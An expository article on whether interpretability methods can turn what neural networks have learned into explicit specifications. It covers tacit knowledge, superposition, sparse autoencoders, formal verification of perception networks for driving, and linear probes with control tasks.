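# Whether interpretability methods can turn learned features into explicit specifications

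## What does it mean to recognise something without being able to specify it?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them on examples until the outputs are mostly right. Networks trained this way can recognise pedestrians, although nobody has managed to write a complete definition of a pedestrian, and can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Training does not produce a statement of what the network detects. Interpretability researchers try to recover one, and how close they can get to a specification is an open question. A specification is an explicit statement of which inputs should count as instances, precise enough to check a system against.

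### Tacit knowledge

People also recognise things that they cannot define. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this ability tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses faces as an example. Almost any description of a friend fits millions of other people, yet we can recognise the friend at a glance. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness chose the nearest eyes, lips and chin. Even then, they used the resulting composite only as one clue among others. Polanyi argued that a person attends to the face as a whole and relies on its particulars without attending to them.

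The idea that someone can recognise something without being able to specify it combines two different claims. The first is that the person has not found out which particulars they rely on. This can change. Polanyi conceded that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, even if the person who has the skill could never have named them. The second is that every definition ends in pointing at examples, so the learner has to make a leap that the teacher cannot put into words. This seems right, but it applies to "octagon" as much as to a friend's face, so it cannot be what makes faces special.

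Philosophers still disagree about how much tacit knowledge can become explicit. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets out the position that some knowledge is tacit only for contingent reasons and could later become explicit, while knowledge embedded in the life of a society is the hardest to make explicit. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes the opposite view, that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down for structural reasons. It cites the history of expert systems, which were programs built from rules that engineers elicited from specialists, and which still fell short after decades of work. That history shows that one way of extracting rules worked badly, but it doesn't establish whether the rules exist.

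### A skill that somebody did write down

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. They spend around half a second examining the "bead", a structure the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often report having no idea how they decide.

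For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region in each of 18 pictures. Carlson could show them where to look. The two psychologists then spotted the difference in shape themselves, which is that the male bead is convex and the female bead is flat or concave. When they showed him a sketch of the contrast, he agreed with it.

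They then tested it on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half showed males. The group at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bead. It described the male's bead as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and the female's as pointed or flattish, with drawings of each. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The group at Buffalo repeated the task without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years of experience, scored 72%.

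The picture test differed from a sexer's usual work, so its results don't show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. The pictures came from a collection made to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead and watch it move. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1%, compared with 89.8% for the instructed novices. The researchers also thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job, which requires skilled handling as well as visual judgment.

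The pictures people got wrong are more revealing. Picture by picture, the novices' accuracy correlated with the professionals' at .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards, which was higher than the .57 between two random halves of the professionals. So the novices picked up the experts' mistakes from the sheet along with their skill, as one would expect if it describes how the experts really judge.

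The result warrants caution because the psychologists worked out the contrast from the same 18 pictures that they used as the test, and the two groups of novices came from different universities instead of being split at random. The rule also cannot be applied when the shape of the bead is not apparent. In those cases, sexers probably match the chick to types they remember, and they reported needing several extra years to learn the rarest of these.

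Horsey argues more generally that recognition that feels instantaneous still relies on separate cues. Part of his evidence is that people asked to judge whether a word names a flower sometimes accept "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they convert letters into sounds even though they feel they take in the word whole. His argument makes it plausible that there are cues to find, but there may be many of them, and they may not have names.

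### How a network holds such an ability

A programmer can open an expert system's files and read its rules, but a neural network has no such file. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, follows the philosopher Martin Davies in placing tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and merely behaving as the rule would predict. Matching behaviour is not enough for tacit knowledge, because a network that sorts cats from dogs in line with the rule "pointy ears mean cat" may conform equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat". To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the network must contain a structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the output. Budding argues that language models can meet this condition, although Davies thought neural networks could not.

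An image enters a network as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made of many units. In a typical design, a unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a ReLU, which passes the total on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to edges and curves, and units in later layers that respond to floppy ears or wheels. These properties of the input, which the network represents internally, are called features.

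The search for features is harder because some units carry more than one. Olah and colleagues also describe a unit, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle property that the three share. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and these units are one reason they study directions as well as individual units. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, treated as a single signal. If x is the list of the units' activities and d the list of weights, the strength of the signal is x · d, the sum of each activity times its weight. A single unit is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

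The leading explanation for why training produces such mixtures is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap only a little. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. Each feature's signal is the dot product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the signals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative signals to zero, leaving only the correct one. When the first two features are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the signals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are detected at half strength. Superposition therefore works tolerably as long as few features occur at once, but it makes each unit's activity depend on several features.

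*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, lists three ways other than superposition in which a unit can respond to unrelated things. In one of them, the features do not overlap at all but are not aligned with individual units. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), single-meaning and polysemantic units can occur in the same layer, possibly because the most frequent or important features get their own units.

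A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activity x of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ + error

Here dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, fᵢ says how strongly it is active on this input, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes each strength from the activity itself, as fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned too. Training minimises the average of

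‖error‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises every active direction, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, so up to 35% may remain in the error term, which any description based on the dictionary alone leaves out. *Causal Interpretation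 of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that in image networks the directions capture object parts and textures.

A dictionary is not yet a specification. Its entries are lists of numbers, and somebody has to work out what each one responds to. The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. A broad feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several narrower features in a larger one, an effect that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) analyses mathematically. The method also assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time, and the autoencoder will return a dictionary even for a network where this is false.

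### Three kinds of description, and what to ask of them

An explicit description of a feature can take several forms. A verbal description says in ordinary language what the feature responds to, such as "a red octagon". A measurement rule sets conditions on quantities that one can measure without the network. For a red octagon, it might require eight straight edges, corners within 5 degrees of 135 degrees, and a hue inside a stated band. A formal specification is a statement in logic or code that a machine can check. It could be a program that takes pixel values and returns yes or no, along with the claim that the network gives the same answer on every image in a stated set.

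Verbal descriptions and measurement rules differ in who can use them as well as in precision. The chick-sexing sheet was a verbal description with drawings, but the contrast behind it is close to a measurement rule, because an instrument could determine whether a contour bulges. Biederman and Shiffrar point out that people see at once whether a contour is straight or curved but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. So a rule full of exact angles may suit a machine but be nearly useless to a person.

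A description's fidelity is how closely its verdicts match the network's, whether or not the network is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A description can match the network's outputs without matching its intermediate steps, as the two rules about cats illustrate.

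One test of a specification is whether people can apply it without running the network. Templeton and colleagues found a direction, number 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary, that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. "Direction 31,164,353 is active" is an exact condition, but checking it requires running the language model and the autoencoder. Any reader can apply the description "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", but it is less exact.

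A faithful description of a network can still be hard for a person to grasp. The network's weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how little understanding they provide. Whether a description can be grasped also depends on the reader. Budding observes that a structure that can't be described in everyday words may still have a description in scientific or technical terms.

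The final question is whether the description matches the intended specification, meaning what the designers wanted the network to recognise. Budding recounts a case in which an image classifier labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its data carried a watermark. "The image has this watermark" would be a faithful description that is easy to apply and understand, but it is not what the designers intended. An interpretability method that produced this description would have worked well, and it would have revealed a fault in the classifier.

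### Measuring fidelity

To see how fidelity can be measured, suppose a network labels 100 of 1,000 images "stop sign". Someone proposes that it detects red octagons, and a rule based on this proposal accepts 90 of the 1,000 images, including 80 of the 100 that the network labelled "stop sign".

| | Network: stop sign | Network: not a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: yes | 80 | 10 |
| Rule: no | 20 | 890 |

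The rule and the network agree on 970 images, or 97%, but a rule that always answers no agrees with the network on 90%. Most of the 970 matches are images that nobody would take for a stop sign. Adding 9,000 more pictures of meadows, which both reject, would raise the agreement rate to 99.7% without making the rule any better.

Two other measures leave out the meadows. Precision is the share of the rule's accepted images that the network also accepts, here 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of the network's accepted images that the rule also accepts, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The rule that always answers no has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it accepts nothing. In machine learning, the reference for these measures is usually the true labels, but here it is the network's output because the aim is to describe the network.

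The difference matters for the 20 images that the rule misses. If they show real stop signs half covered in snow, the network has learned something that "red octagon" leaves out. If they show bare grey poles at road junctions, the rule detects stop signs better than the network does but still describes the network poorly, and the designers need to see those images most.

Even perfect scores would show only that the rule is behaviourally faithful on the images tested. Nearly every red octagon by a road has the word STOP on it, so a network that relied on the lettering would match the rule on almost every image. Finding out whether the network uses the octagon or the lettering requires either images that have one without the other, such as a blank red octagon, or an intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity to see whether the output changes with it.

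## Why is a specification for perception hard to write, and what do engineers use instead?

Tests can only check a network on images that somebody has collected. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network meets a formal specification on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the network, a description of the inputs, and the correct output for each one. Engineers can already describe the network, because they can read off its every weight and operation. For perception, they do not know how to write the description of the inputs or specify the correct outputs.

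### How a proof about a network works

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes in detail a common method that turns the network into a long list of logical constraints. A few constraints for each ReLU unit fix its output for any given inputs. The engineer then adds the negation of the property to be proved and uses a program called a solver to look for values that satisfy the whole list. The property holds if no such values exist, and any that do are a counterexample.

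For example, we can prove that a unit computing ReLU(2x − 1) outputs 0 for every x between 0 and 0.4. A counterexample would need 2x − 1 to be positive, which requires x to be above 0.5. No x in the range meets that condition, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many values in it.

Writing a specification as inequalities on the inputs works well when the inputs already have a meaning. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Another team had implemented it as a neural network and proved several safety properties of it. The inputs include the position of an intruding aircraft, so the team could write those properties as inequalities. A car's camera supplies only a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows which inequalities on pixels amount to "there is a pedestrian ahead".

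Xie and colleagues argue that anyone who could write a complete specification for perception could program a detector directly and would not need machine learning. Their argument is mostly right, although a specification could be correct and still too slow to run in a car. A specification can also be useful without settling every case.

### Defining a pedestrian by its parts

The problem matters in practice because safety standards depend on specifications. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics and software in cars, engineers should specify each component completely and check each stage of the design against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated how many of the standard's recommended methods remain usable when either the specification or a readable implementation is missing, giving more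 weight to the more strongly recommended methods. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remain, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network for detecting pedestrians usually has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation.

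The training set cannot replace the missing specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, but the training set is finite and often contains few of the most dangerous situations because they are rare.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore looked for partial specifications. They suggest a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, which is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. In logic, this becomes roughly:

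Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′, h)

Here I is the image and the small letters stand for parts of it. The condition misses someone who is in a wheelchair, has one arm or has their head behind a sign, so it is only meant to be sufficient. Even then, an image that meets it is only highly likely to show a person, since a shop-window mannequin would also pass.

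A more basic difficulty is that a computer cannot apply the formula to an array of pixels without definitions of "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head". These terms are as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. If a leg is defined as a thigh, a knee and a shin, those terms need definitions too. The definitions would have to continue until they reached quantities measurable in the image, such as edges and angles, and a leg in a long coat has few edges in common with a bare one. Salay and Czarnecki propose using a jointed wire-frame model of the body instead of logic, since a program can fit one to an image directly. But the model they have in mind learns part of its content from examples, so engineers would still have to trust something learned.

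A necessary condition works better. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so when the detector is unsure, the car can treat every object below that height as a pedestrian. Sensors such as lidar and radar can help measure an object's size and distance without anyone having to define a person. Engineers can also specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which is enough if the car only needs to avoid hitting things, but not if it can avoid only one of two obstacles and must know which one is a person.

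### Local robustness

Most verification research on image classifiers sidesteps the definition of the object. It asks instead whether small changes to a particular image leave the label unchanged. This property is called local robustness, and Xie and colleagues write it as follows:

d(x\*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x\*), for every x

Here f is the classifier, x\* is a chosen image and d measures the distance between two images, usually as the largest change in any single pixel. The number ε is the largest distance allowed. The property is worth proving because many classifiers fail it, and their labels can change after alterations too small for a person to notice.

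However, the formula only compares the network's outputs with each other. If the network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "road" and gives every nearby image the same label, it is perfectly robust around that photograph. Researchers often also require the label of x\* to be correct, but a person has to supply the correct label for each image.

Each proof also covers only a tiny region. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest ε in the field's 2021 annual verification competition was 0.05. For every digit, even the two most similar images were much further apart than that. A proof about one handwritten 7 therefore covers no other 7 in the collection, and proofs about all the training images would cover none of the test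 images. Raising ε does not solve this. Geng and colleagues found that altering an image of a 1 by a distance of 0.2 could make the network classify it as an 8.

A specification could require robustness everywhere, meaning that any two images within ε of each other must have the same label. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that verifying this is intractable. The requirement would also be wrong if applied to all possible pixel grids, because it would force every picture to have the same label. With ε at 0.05, one can turn any picture into any other in 20 steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.05 at each step, and the label would have to stay the same throughout. Limiting the requirement to realistic pictures would avoid this, but that would require a definition of a realistic picture, which nobody can write.

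### Simulators and learned renderers

CAMUS, the framework that Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose, gets its definition from a simulator. Carmakers already train and test networks on simulated scenes. A simulator takes a list of settings s, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, and produces an image g(s). Engineers can then require that, for every s:

Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Φ could require the network's output f(g(s)) to be a command to brake whenever the settings s place a pedestrian in the car's path. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the settings already record where the pedestrians are.

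They also suggest dividing the network into a perception part p, which recovers the settings from the image, and a reasoning part that decides what to do. The requirement on perception is

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s

so the recovered settings must be close to the true ones. If traffic rules change, engineers need to verify only the reasoning part again.

Such a proof would cover combinations of conditions that human testers are unlikely to think of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a partly self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If truck colour and sky brightness are both simulator settings, the proof must cover that combination. The proof will help on a real road only if the simulator reproduces what a camera records in such light.

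The simulator's drawings now define what a pedestrian is. If all its pedestrians walk upright, a network could pass while missing everyone in a wheelchair. This definition doesn't need a learned component, but engineers have to trust that the simulator's programmers covered the relevant cases and drew them realistically. Engineers also have to write the requirement carefully. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a lorry changes s without changing the image, so no network could recover that setting.

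In 2019, CAMUS was more a proposal than a working method. Its toy problem used small black-and-white images in which single white pixels stood for obstacles, and the network had to raise an alert if any of them lay in the bottom half. A programmer could write that detector in one line. CAMUS claims a proof for this network in its abstract but leaves the experimental results to a later version. It also had no general way yet to translate a simulator into logic.

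Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, got round the translation problem by training a network to do the simulator's job. Their task was to estimate a car's distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. They then trained a decoder G, which turns a distance d and an angle θ into an image, and separately trained the perception network P, which estimates the distance from an image. They asked a solver to prove that

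|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for every distance and angle in a given range. They divided the range into 400 cells, each containing infinitely many combinations. The solver proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and reached no verdict in 126. This took 208 hours.

In a second experiment, they added breaks of varying width to the lane marking and let the decoder learn a setting for them. They also changed the perception network and loosened the tolerance to 0.5 metres. The solver verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

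Each counterexample is a distance and an angle at which the perception network fails, which is more informative than an altered image. Serrano and colleagues call the proofs correct "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that they hold for the images the decoder produces. Those images scored 0.823 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The team also trained both networks on the same images, so a kind of road scene missing from the data would be missing from the definition as well. The method suits lane markings because distance and angle are already defined, but for pedestrians, somebody would first have to decide which settings describe every pedestrian.

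### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues accept that part of the specification will be a neural network and write the rest in logic. Suppose f controls a car. They propose training another network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and then proving that

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

for every image x. They call g a specification network. The solver needs no new mathematics for this, since it can handle the constraints for both networks at once.

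Xie and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST and on ten kinds of German traffic sign, with very small networks. One property required that whenever a specification network recognised a certain class, the main network chose that class too. For the traffic signs, the solver proved this for every network they tested. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every test except one, which ran out of time. Another property required two networks trained for the same task to give nearly the same outputs on every image. This property failed in every test on both datasets. The failures are not surprising, because Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties, but they suggest that two networks trained to recognise the same thing will usually disagree on some possible images.

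When the networks disagree, a person has to look at the image to find out which one is wrong. Engineers still have to trust the specification network, g, even if the two agree. If g does not recognise a stop sign half covered in snow, the property requires nothing of the car at that junction. If g always output "no", the property would be true of any car, so engineers also need to know how many real stop signs g misses, and they can only find that out by testing.

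Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. They suggest that regulators could eventually supply such networks as references. That would make g more trustworthy, but the evidence for trusting it would still be statistical.

A solver that searches all pixel grids can also return counterexamples that don't look like anything on a road. To exclude these, engineers add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It tends to reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so engineers can limit the property to images with a small reconstruction error. They then have to trust a second learned component, because the autoencoder determines which images count as realistic.

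### Patterns of internal activity as specifications

Geng and colleagues looked for the specification inside the network being verified. In a ReLU network, each unit is either active (its summed input is positive) or inactive. They ran all the training images of a digit through the network and recorded how often each unit was active. They put a unit on the "on" list if it was active for at least a share δ of the images, and on the "off" list if it was active for at most 1 − δ. An image fits the digit's pattern if every unit on the "on" list is active and every unit on the "off" list is inactive.

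With δ = 1, the lists contain only units that never varied. Lowering δ adds units that varied a little, which makes the pattern stricter. The effect on the pattern for the digit 1 was as follows:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that fit (out of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, the solver proved that the network classifies as a 1 every possible pixel grid that fits the pattern, however far it is from any training image. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can fit the patterns of two different digits at that setting. But at δ = 1, for any two patterns, they could construct images that fitted both.

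This goes far beyond local robustness, since the pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, while neighbourhoods of training images covered none. Coverage was lower for the other digits, between 71% and 82% at the same setting. The results were also weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, even though the team combined the patterns with a limit on pixel changes and checked only one wrong label for each image. At the largest limit they tried, they could verify at most three of seven images.

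Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. A machine can check whether an image fits the pattern, but only by running the network, because the pattern consists of two lists of its units. So the entire definition is learned, and it comes from the system it is supposed to check.

### Checking "wheels more than ears"

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wanted specifications that people could read. Their language, Con_spec, has the following syntax:

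E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

The expression >(x, con₁, con₂) means that the first concept is present more strongly than the second in image x, and predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns x to class c. One can join these with "not", "and" and "or", and so also express "if … then". An example is

predict(x, truck) ⇒ >(x, wheels, ears)

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. The language also has a shorthand, hasCon(x, con), for a concept that is stronger than every other concept on a list.

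The strength of a concept comes from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, and its training makes the embedding of an image point in nearly the same direction as that of its caption. For each concept, Mangal and colleagues averaged the embeddings of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction q. The strength of the concept in an image with embedding z is the cosine of the angle between them:

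cos(z, q) = z · q / (‖z‖ ‖q‖)

The network they wanted to check was ResNet18, an image classifier that has its own 512-number embeddings. These do not line up with CLIP's, so the researchers fitted an affine map between the two, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant:

z = Mw + b

Here w is ResNet18's embedding of an image. They chose M and b to minimise the average squared distance between Mw + b and CLIP's embedding of the same image. Like a probe, the map is a small model trained on another network's activity.

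This arrangement makes the proofs cheap. Both cosines in a comparison are divided by the same ‖z‖, which therefore cancels, so "wheels more than ears" becomes

z · q₁ / ‖q₁‖ > z · q₂ / ‖q₂‖

This is a linear inequality in w. ResNet18's final layer, which turns the 512 numbers into a score for each class, is also linear, so a solver could check each statement within seconds.

They tested the method on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and ears. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks, and the ten classes together had 522. On the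 test photographs of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving text.

The proofs were less successful. Mangal and colleagues had to choose a set of embeddings to cover, so they took the embeddings of images that ResNet18 classified as trucks and drew a box around them, using the smallest and largest value in each dimension. They then measured how badly each statement could fail inside the box. Using only correctly classified images reduced the violations for every statement, and dividing the embeddings into 11 smaller boxes reduced them further. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one embedding. They conclude that the statements hold only in small regions, much as in proofs of local robustness.

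Some of the violations may not matter, because a box contains embeddings that no photograph produces. Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one for wheels and one for ears, and two photographs of trucks gave (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.2). The wheel value is higher in both, but the smallest box around them also contains (0.5, 0.6), where the ear value is higher. If the final layer still classifies that embedding as a truck, the solver reports a counterexample, even if no photograph could produce it.

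Engineers have to trust two learned components, CLIP and the map from ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's. The map accounts for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings of the test images. CLIP correctly classified one image of a plane that ResNet18 misclassified as a ship. When the researchers passed ResNet18's embedding of that image through the map, CLIP's classifier also labelled it a ship. They present this as evidence that the two spaces are not perfectly aligned, which is true, but a good description of ResNet18 should preserve its mistakes.

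The proofs also cover only ResNet18's final layer. The earlier layers do nearly all the processing that turns pixels into something like "truck", but they affect the proofs only by determining where the boxes lie. The statement about wheels and ears does not establish that ResNet18 uses wheels to recognise trucks, since a truck's embedding might point towards "wheels" only because captions often mention the two together.

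### Described behaviour and intended behaviour

The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark shows what can go wrong when a specification comes from the network itself. If someone applied Geng and colleagues' method to it, units that respond to the watermark would go on the "on" list, because they would be active for nearly all the training pictures of horses. A solver might then prove that every image fitting the pattern receives the label "horse". The proof would be valid, but it would show only that the network's label is consistent with its own internal activity, whether or not the image contains a horse.

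Such a specification can still help engineers find unusual images and questionable labels. An image that fits no pattern is unusual for the network, and engineers could have the system pass it to a person. They can also examine cases where a pattern and a label disagree. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that conflicts with their verified pattern for the digit 1, and they treat it as a flaw in the data. They may well be right, since people also find some of these digits ambiguous. But the proof does not establish whether the label is correct, so deciding that requires looking at the image and knowing what a 7 is.

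Comparing a network with what its designers intended requires a reference that does not come from the network. This could be a height limit for pedestrians, measured distances to a lane marking, or human labels for test images, but each covers only part of what the designers want. A specification network trained on other data is partly independent, but it may have learned the same shortcut if both datasets contain the same watermark.

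Salay and Czarnecki require that a person be able to understand the limits of a specification by examining it. The activation patterns don't meet this requirement. They have an exact meaning, and a solver can reason about them, but nobody can tell from a list of units whether it describes horses or a watermark. Con_spec does better because its statements use ordinary words. But a reader may take "wheels" in its ordinary sense, while in the proof it stands for a direction in CLIP's embeddings. Mangal and colleagues could check whether the two match only by testing the direction on photographs.

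## What does a probe establish?

Mangal and colleagues got their direction for "wheels" from captions, but the most common way to find a direction for a named property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a network's internal activity.

To look for wheels in an image classifier, researchers could collect photographs with and without wheels, run them all through the network and record the activity z of one layer for each. They would then choose weights w and a constant b so that

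g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

is close to 1 for photographs with wheels and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe of this form is called linear because it only weights and adds the activities. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the network's own weights frozen, so the probe has to work with whatever the network already computes. The researchers then measure its accuracy on new photographs.

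*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and reports that a linear probe can separate the classes better at each successive layer. A layer can't add information about an image that wasn't already in the pixels, but information can be present and still be hard to use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, give the example of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original and is far harder to understand. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how easy a property is to read off a layer with a weighted sum.

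### Has the probe learned the property itself?

If a probe accurately predicts parts of speech from a language model's activity, the model may represent grammar. Or the model may represent only which word it is reading, and the probe has learned from its training labels that "river" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task, as long as the activity preserves the input.

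They propose checking this with a control task, which has the same form as the real task but random answers. For example, suppose that two probes have to distinguish nouns from verbs. For the control task, we toss a coin once for every word in the vocabulary and label it A or B. "River" might get A and "carry" B, and each word keeps its label wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

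| | Noun or verb | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Probe 2 | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

Probe 2 is slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved nearly all of that accuracy by memorising words. Probe 1 is poor at memorising, so its 95% accuracy is better evidence that the model's activity distinguishes nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang found much the same with real probes, which they trained to predict 45 parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate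 on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

Low selectivity does not prove that the property is missing, since a probe that can memorise words may not have relied on memorisation to predict the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its proposed probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

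A control task also has to preserve any shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

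### Does the network use the property?

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information about a property is present in the network. The network may represent the property without it affecting the output, so finding out whether the network uses it requires an experiment that measures the output.

One approach is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's answer "zebra", they train a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones. The concept activation vector v is the direction, of length 1, that points straight across the probe's boundary towards the striped side. For each photograph x of a zebra, they then calculate

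S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z is the layer's activity for x, h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of z, and ∇h is the gradient of h. S(x) is positive if moving z slightly towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so it is 0.9 if S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100.

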